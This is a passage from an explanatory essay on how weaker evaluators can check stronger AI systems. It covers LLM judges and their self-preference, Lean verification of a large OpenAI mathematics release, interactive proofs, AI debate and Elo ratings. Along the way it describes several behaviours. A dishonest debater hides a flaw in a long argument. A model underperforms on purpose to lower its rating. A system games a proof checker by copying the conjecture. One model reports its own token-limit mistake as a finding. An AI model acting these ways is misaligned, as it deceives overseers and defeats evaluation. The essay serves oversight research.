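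An evaluator can also apply the correction to each subject separately, since a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger in some subjects. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the gain did not exceed a factor of two in any of MMLU's 57 subjects. It exceeded that in six subjects when Claude judged the weaker GPT-4.

All these models are old, but the proof depends only on which model is more accurate, not on how advanced they are. A factor-of-two saving can still be worthwhile. The 510 contracts mentioned at the start cost about $2 million to annotate, and half of that would pay for a lot of judging. But the evaluator would still need hundreds of expert marks, when she might have hoped to need only a handful.

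### Assuming limits on the judge's errors

The factor of two assumes that the evaluator has to learn the judge's error rates from expert marks on the model she is testing. If she already knew them, she could work backwards from the judge's marks. Suppose the judge flags a share t of the model's wrong answers and a share f of its right ones. If the model is wrong a share θ (theta) of the time, the judge flags

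f + (t − f)θ

of all its answers. With t = 80% and f = 5%, a judge that flags 12.5% of the answers implies a failure rate of (12.5 − 5)/75, or 10%.

When the judge's error rates are known, the saving has no fixed limit. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) gives it as a factor of 1 + kr², where k is the number of judge-only marks per expert mark. If r² = 0.4 and k = 100, each expert mark is worth 41, compared with fewer than two when the evaluator has to learn the error rates.

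If her assumptions are wrong, more data won't correct them. If she believed that f was 10% when it was really 5%, she would estimate a failure rate of 3.6% from the same 12.5%, and another million marks from the judge would only make her more confident in that estimate. Overestimating t by the same five points would lower the estimate only to 9.4%. As Shen and colleagues point out, errors in f matter most when failures are rare, as they usually are with modern models.

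Their own, more cautious method estimates the failure rate and both error rates together, but keeps each error rate within a 75% interval calculated from the expert marks. The intervals narrow as more marks come in. When there are few expert marks, a slightly wrong interval can still improve the estimate, because it reduces random error by more than the bias it adds. With enough data, the bias outweighs this reduction, and an unrestricted estimate is better.

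The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other ways of combining the two kinds of marks. Dividing the answers into groups by the judge's confidence, with separate limits for each group, raised this to about 30%. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of expert marks, those gains are equivalent to having about 10% and 43% more expert marks. Both results come from judges much larger than the models they judged, such as Llama-3.3-70B judging Alpaca-7B, so they don't show how the method works when the judge is the weaker model.

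In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the judge's error rates to decide whether a model's failure rate is below a required limit. They estimate those rates from a small set of expert marks and make the test stricter to allow for uncertainty in the estimates. Suppose the limit is 25%, the judge flags 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and the test uses 100 expert marks and 10,000 from the judge. The judge would flag 30% of the answers from a model exactly at the limit. Under their formula, a model passes only if the judge flags fewer than about 25% of its answers, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 19%.

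If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, the model could pass with a failure rate of about 24%. With the 100 expert marks alone, the failure rate would have to be below about 18%. In this example, having to estimate the judge's error rates removes nearly all the benefit of the 10,000 extra marks. Feng and colleagues call this loss the "oracle gap" and found it in every practical method they tried. They acknowledge that prediction-powered inference detects safe models somewhat more often, but prefer their own method because it shows what kind of errors the judge makes.

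An evaluator could avoid that work by reusing error rates measured on an earlier model, but those rates may not apply to the new one. In the yes/no example, the judge wrongly rejects 6% of A's right answers and 16% of B's. An evaluator who measured the judge carefully on A and applied those rates to B would be confident in the wrong limits for B.

### Giving the judge sources and reference answers

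An evaluator can give a weak judge information that the model's answer doesn't contain, instead of correcting the judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that searched for the cost of adding a second floor to a house and replied that the passages it had found didn't include that cost. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong in three tries. When it was also given the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price per square foot.

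Across three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more, access to the source documents affected agreement with human annotators more than the choice of judge did. On a collection of claims that the annotators had checked against sources, the judges' balanced agreement with them was 57 to 59% without the sources and 78 to 80% with them. Dorner and colleagues show that r² can't exceed one less than twice the balanced agreement. If these rates held for a single model, adding the best judge's marks could make each expert mark as informative as at most 1.2 expert marks alone if the judge had no sources, and at most 2.4 if it had them.

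Reference answers helped on questions with a single right answer. On news summaries, where many versions are acceptable, the source article had raised the judge's precision, the share of its complaints that point to a real error, but a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. The judge may have treated differences from the reference as mistakes. Kumar and colleagues also wrote down numerical predictions before running their experiments. Only 32 of the 81 they tested succeeded, so the measurements are more reliable than the theory behind them.

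A reference answer usually costs as much as other expert work, but the evaluator can reuse it for every later model. Source documents are cheaper, but they help only if the answer is supposed to follow from them. Neither is available for a problem no expert has solved.

### Judges that prefer answers like their own

In the yes/no example, A did well because it made more of the same mistakes as the judge. The judge itself would score 100%, because it would make all of the same mistakes. Judges that rate answers on quality also seem to favour their own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* describes early experiments that compared the scores, from one to five, that language models gave their own news summaries with the scores they gave others'. GPT-4 was much better than two weaker models at recognising its own summaries.

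A judge that prefers its own answers isn't necessarily biased, since a strong model's answers may really be better. Questions with known answers can help separate the two explanations. If the judge prefers its own wrong answer to another model's right one, quality can't be the reason. But it might mistake that wrong answer for the right one whichever model wrote it, so the evaluator also has to check how often the judge prefers other models' wrong answers on the same questions.

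A more capable model may not be a fairer judge. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse.

A judge that does well on other models' work can also do worse on its own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, a model had to tell correct code from incorrect code. It rated a random correct piece above a random incorrect one 99% of the time when the code came from another source, but 89% of the time when it had just written the code itself. An evaluator who had tested the judge only on a fixed collection of other models' code would have missed this drop.

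A model can also misjudge its own work when it isn't comparing it with anyone else's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It reported these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. A judge that shared this misunderstanding would have accepted the report.

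Subtracting the judge's measured bias also corrects for self-preference, as long as experts mark a sample of each model's answers separately. If they mark only other models' answers, the evaluator will underestimate how much the judge favours its own answers. Choosing a judge from a different developer avoids direct self-preference, but the judge and the model it grades may still have learned the same mistakes.

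## What a weaker evaluator can check

A judge that errs at least as often as the model it grades can at most double the value of expert marks. For some tasks, though, an evaluator can almost perfectly grade work she could never have done herself. Mathematics is the clearest case, because a computer can check a proof step by step. Such checking became a practical concern in October 2026, when OpenAI published more new mathematics in a day than anyone could read.

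### The release of 6 October

OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

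OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it made progress on 372 of them, or 9.3%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that, by OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or just under 6% of the problems posed. Outsiders can calculate these rates only because OpenAI reported how many problems it had tried. When the company published ten earlier results in August, Willison (2026) noted that it didn't say how many attempts had failed.

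About 45% of the 722 papers OpenAI released came with code in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the papers that had no Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had broken an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on.

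### What Lean checks

A Lean proof has to include every step, even those a journal proof would leave for a trained reader to fill in. A fairly small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and the axioms. The kernel needs no mathematical insight and no information about how anyone found the proof. It rejects the whole proof if any step fails, for example because of a sign error that breaks the argument.

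Fermat's Last Theorem takes a line or two to state in Lean. Anthropic's formal proof of it runs to 13 million lines of code, and Xena's author needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to check it. The computer checks the proof, but a person still has to read the statement and decide whether it says what mathematicians mean by the theorem. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that people can supervise much stronger systems this way, because checking the translation of a statement takes far less work than checking its proof.

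Even a short statement can contain a mistake that is easy to miss. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which requires that aⁿ + bⁿ never equal cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake is harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a typing error required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, there would be no cases to check, and Lean would accept a one-line proof that didn't establish Fermat's Last Theorem.

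How much a person has to read depends on the subject. One of the October results shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues report that its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard library, which experts have checked. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries, requires far more reading. The company Axiom has proved it in Lean, but the definitions behind the statement take about 5,600 lines, most of them written by AI, and Xena's author had not met anyone who had checked them all. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Lean accepted the proof, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and so unprovable.

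A certificate also covers only what the code states. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. The same distinction came up in December, when OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean accepted the proof that one such space exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) points out that the accompanying papers go further and claim there are infinitely many.

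The evaluator should also look at the axioms. According to the Lean manual, a false axiom allows a proof of anything, and Lean can't check whether new axioms are consistent. Reservoir describes a tool called Comparator that checks that a proof uses only approved axioms. It can also run a second, independent checker, which helps because the kernel may have bugs, and people found one in 2026. But Comparator can't prevent every trick. Suppose a system must fill in a blank and prove that a conjecture is equivalent to what it filled in. The system could copy the conjecture into the blank and prove that it is equivalent to itself.

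As of mid-November, nobody had systematically run all these checks on the October papers. Xena's author saw no reason to expect any of them to fail.

### Papers without Lean code

Checking the papers without code requires expert readers. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's notice that the manuscripts are at different stages of verification and that some unformalized results "could have issues". OpenAI had the same problem in February, when it tried ten research problems that leading mathematicians had set from their own unpublished work. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes correctness there as hard to establish without expert review. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, OpenAI first thought six of its solutions were right and then took one back.

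By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the new papers and repaired another 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. But these are only the errors found in four days, so the total could be higher. An error in one paper can also affect others that rely on it. For example, the proof that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions uses two other results from the same release.

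Some mathematicians want more than a certificate. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but that his belief is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. He also objects to calling problems solved on the day of release, before mathematicians could examine the solutions. This is a reasonable complaint about mathematics, where people want to understand why a theorem is true, but an evaluator measuring what a model can do only needs to know that it is true.

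### A floor and no ceiling

The release establishes a high minimum for the model's ability. About 250 theorems have a Lean proof, not counting the 38 whose code covers something else, and these would establish that minimum even if every other paper were wrong. Luck can't explain these successes, since nobody writes a correct 199-page proof about the zeta function by accident. Memorisation can't explain them either, because no proofs existed to memorise. An evaluator who can't follow any of the arguments can still conclude that the model can solve problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

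The evaluator knows less about how much help the model had. According to Leech and colleagues, only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. The proofs therefore set a lower bound on what the model can do together with whatever OpenAI did to get the results. That bound covers only problems with an exact statement.

The model made no progress on about 3,600 problems, but that doesn't show the limit of what it can do. OpenAI got the zeta function result outside its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it used far more than three hours of computing. Nobody knows how many of the other problems the model could solve the same way, though larger computing budgets did raise scores on FrontierMath. Open problems also have no known solutions, so nobody can tell whether a failed attempt missed a two-page argument or a book-length one.

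Failures on other tests of open problems are just as hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a set of such problems on which each model gets four tries of up to a million output tokens each. Even if the tries are independent, four failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 53%.

### Checking without being able to solve

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 and 97 work takes one multiplication. Epoch AI also relies on solutions being easier to check than to find. A program tests each proposed solution, and a mathematician confirms the ones it accepts.

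Other claims don't come with anything so easy to check. In mathematics, a graph is a set of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the dots of one can turn it into the other. Someone can prove that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the new names. It is much less obvious what they could show to prove that no renaming works, and with 20 dots there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ renamings to rule out.

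In the 1980s, computer scientists found that an evaluator can check such a claim by asking questions. They called this an interactive proof, and Shieber later modelled the Turing test on it. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised the best-known example. A powerful system, called the prover, says that graphs G and H are not isomorphic, and the evaluator tests it as follows:

1. She tosses a coin to choose G or H and keeps the result secret.
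2. She renames the dots of the chosen graph at random and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover says which graph it came from.
4. She repeats this with a new coin toss and a new renaming each time.

Suppose G is a hexagon and H is a pair of separate triangles. Both have six dots and six lines, with two lines at every dot. But the hexagon stays in one piece however the evaluator renames its dots, so a prover that can tell whether a graph is in one piece will always answer correctly.

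If G and H were isomorphic, a scrambled copy of G would look exactly like a scrambled copy of H. The picture would then contain no information about the coin toss, so the prover would be right half the time, however powerful its computer. The chance of 20 correct answers in a row would be 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, and the chance of at least 18 out of 20 would be about one in 5,000.

The evaluator can mark the answers without telling the graphs apart herself, because she knows how the coin landed. The test works only if that result stays secret. Srivastava's hidden triggers also relied on a secret, but one that was unknown to the evaluator.

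Success is again stronger evidence than failure. Twenty correct answers out of 20 show that the graphs are not isomorphic and that the prover can tell them apart. If the prover gets only 10 right, the graphs might still not be isomorphic, because the prover might be unable to tell them apart or unwilling to say.

### How far questioning can go

In 1990, Adi Shamir proved how much an evaluator can check in this way, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. He showed that a fast evaluator who tosses coins and questions an all-powerful prover can check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve, however slowly, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. She can't check the answers to any other problems. This result is usually written IP = PSPACE, and the problems it covers include whether the first player can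 force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size.

The method turns the claim into one about a very long sum, then replaces that sum with shorter and shorter ones. As a small example, let f(x, y) = x + 2y + xy. Its values for the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 0 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, but suppose the prover says the total is 8.

1. The evaluator asks for f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) as a formula in x. The true formula is 3x + 2, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 7. To support its answer of 8, the prover has to send a different one, such as 4x + 2.
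2. She picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 10, and puts it in place of x. The prover's formula gives 42, so the prover is now committed to saying that f(10, 0) + f(10, 1) = 42. The true value is 32.
3. She asks for f(10, y) as a formula in y. The true formula is 12y + 10. The prover again has to send a false one, such as 22y + 10, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 42.
4. She picks another random number, say 5, and calculates f(10, 5) herself. It is 70, but the prover's formula gives 120.

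The prover escapes detection only if one of the verifier's random numbers is a point where the false formula and the true one agree. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the chance is at most 1 in 101 for each number, or about 2% in all. The verifier can make this chance as small as she likes by choosing from a larger range of numbers.

With 100 variables instead of two, the sum would have about 10³⁰ terms, far too many to add up. The evaluator would still need only 100 rounds of questions and one calculation of f.

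The theorem assumes a prover with unlimited computing power, and real systems may be unable to produce the formulas even when they can answer the question correctly. It also requires a question with an exact mathematical form, and nobody knows how to put a question like "is this a good plan for the hospital?" into that form.

### Debate before a weaker judge

For questions like that, *AI Safety via Debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes having two equally strong systems argue for different answers while a weaker judge picks the winner. When one debater makes a complicated claim, the other attacks the part it considers weakest. The first then defends that part by breaking it down further, until they reach a point small enough for the judge to decide. If every claim rests on ten others and the argument goes six levels deep, there are a million points at the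 bottom, but the judge has to examine only one. In theory, with perfect debaters, a judge who can check only simple steps could correctly answer the same range of problems as in Shamir's theorem.

Debate helped weaker judges in an early experiment with language models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) asked two-choice questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Without debates, weaker models judged 48% of the questions correctly and people judged 60% correctly. After reading debates, the models got 76% right and the people 88%. If the judges' errors fall equally on right and wrong answers, a person's judgment that an answer was correct multiplied the odds that it was by 1.5 without the debate and by about 7 with it. But these judges were weaker only because they hadn't read the stories. Any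 of the people could have answered the questions after reading them, which isn't true of a judge facing mathematics beyond her understanding.

More recent evidence is mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) had people judge statements about COVID-19, a subject on which many already had strong views. Those who read a debate between two AI systems were about 10 percentage points more accurate than those who consulted one system. The comparison is useful because most people have only one adviser.

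Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, studied how the result changes as the gap in ability grows. They measured ability in Elo points, the unit used for ranking chess players. In their version of debate, the weaker system argued for the truth and the stronger one for a falsehood. They estimated that a system 400 points weaker would win 51.7% of the time. A gap of that size normally gives the weaker side a 9% chance, so arguing for the truth roughly made up for the difference in skill. When the weaker system instead had to spot a deliberate flaw in computer code, its estimated chance at the same gap was 10%. Irving and colleagues proposed debate between two equally able systems, so this test is harsher, but it is relevant if nobody can be sure that the best debater is arguing for the truth.

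The most serious objection is that refuting a falsehood may take too much work. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater could build a long argument with a mistake that neither side can find. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, but every step looks plausible. If the judge has time to check 20 steps and nobody can tell her which ones to check, she has a 2% chance of finding the mistake. A sound argument would always pass the same check, so passing it multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by only 1.02. Lean doesn't have this problem, because its kernel checks every step.

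Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a way around the objection in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One debater breaks the claim into parts, and the other estimates the probability that each part is true instead of finding the mistake. The first debater then picks a part and argues that its probability is too high or too low. Brown-Cohen et al. proved that an honest debater can win without needing much more computing power than its opponent, provided that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. An argument with 1,000 steps that must all be true may well violate that condition. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being true, the whole argument has a 37% chance, but if each has a 99.99% chance, the whole argument has a 90% chance.

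### Ranking players by their results

Debate resembles a game, except that the judge's opinion decides who wins. In chess the rules decide, so someone who knows them can rank players by recording their results, without understanding why they chose their moves.

Arpad Elo's rating system, which chess federations adopted in the 1960s and 1970s, does this with a formula. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score is

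1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. This is Rasch's model from the adaptive tests, with an opponent in place of the test item and 174 rating points to one unit of ability. A player 400 points stronger than her opponent should score 10 points out of 11. One who is 50 points stronger should score 57%, and if there are no draws, an evaluator needs about 380 games for an 80% chance of detecting that advantage. She needs many games, but the players' strength makes no difference to how well she can count them.

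Ratings are relative, so they don't measure how close a player comes to perfect play. If a program wins every game, the formula puts no upper limit on its rating, just as a perfect score on three test items gave an infinite estimate of ability, so the evaluator has to find stronger opponents. A program that loses on purpose will get a low rating, and the evaluator can't tell why from the results alone.

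A rating also assumes that a single number can describe strength, and that assumption can fail badly. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, describes a program trained to exploit the weaknesses of KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, yet human amateurs could beat it. Since KataGo beats those amateurs, no set of ratings could fit all three results.
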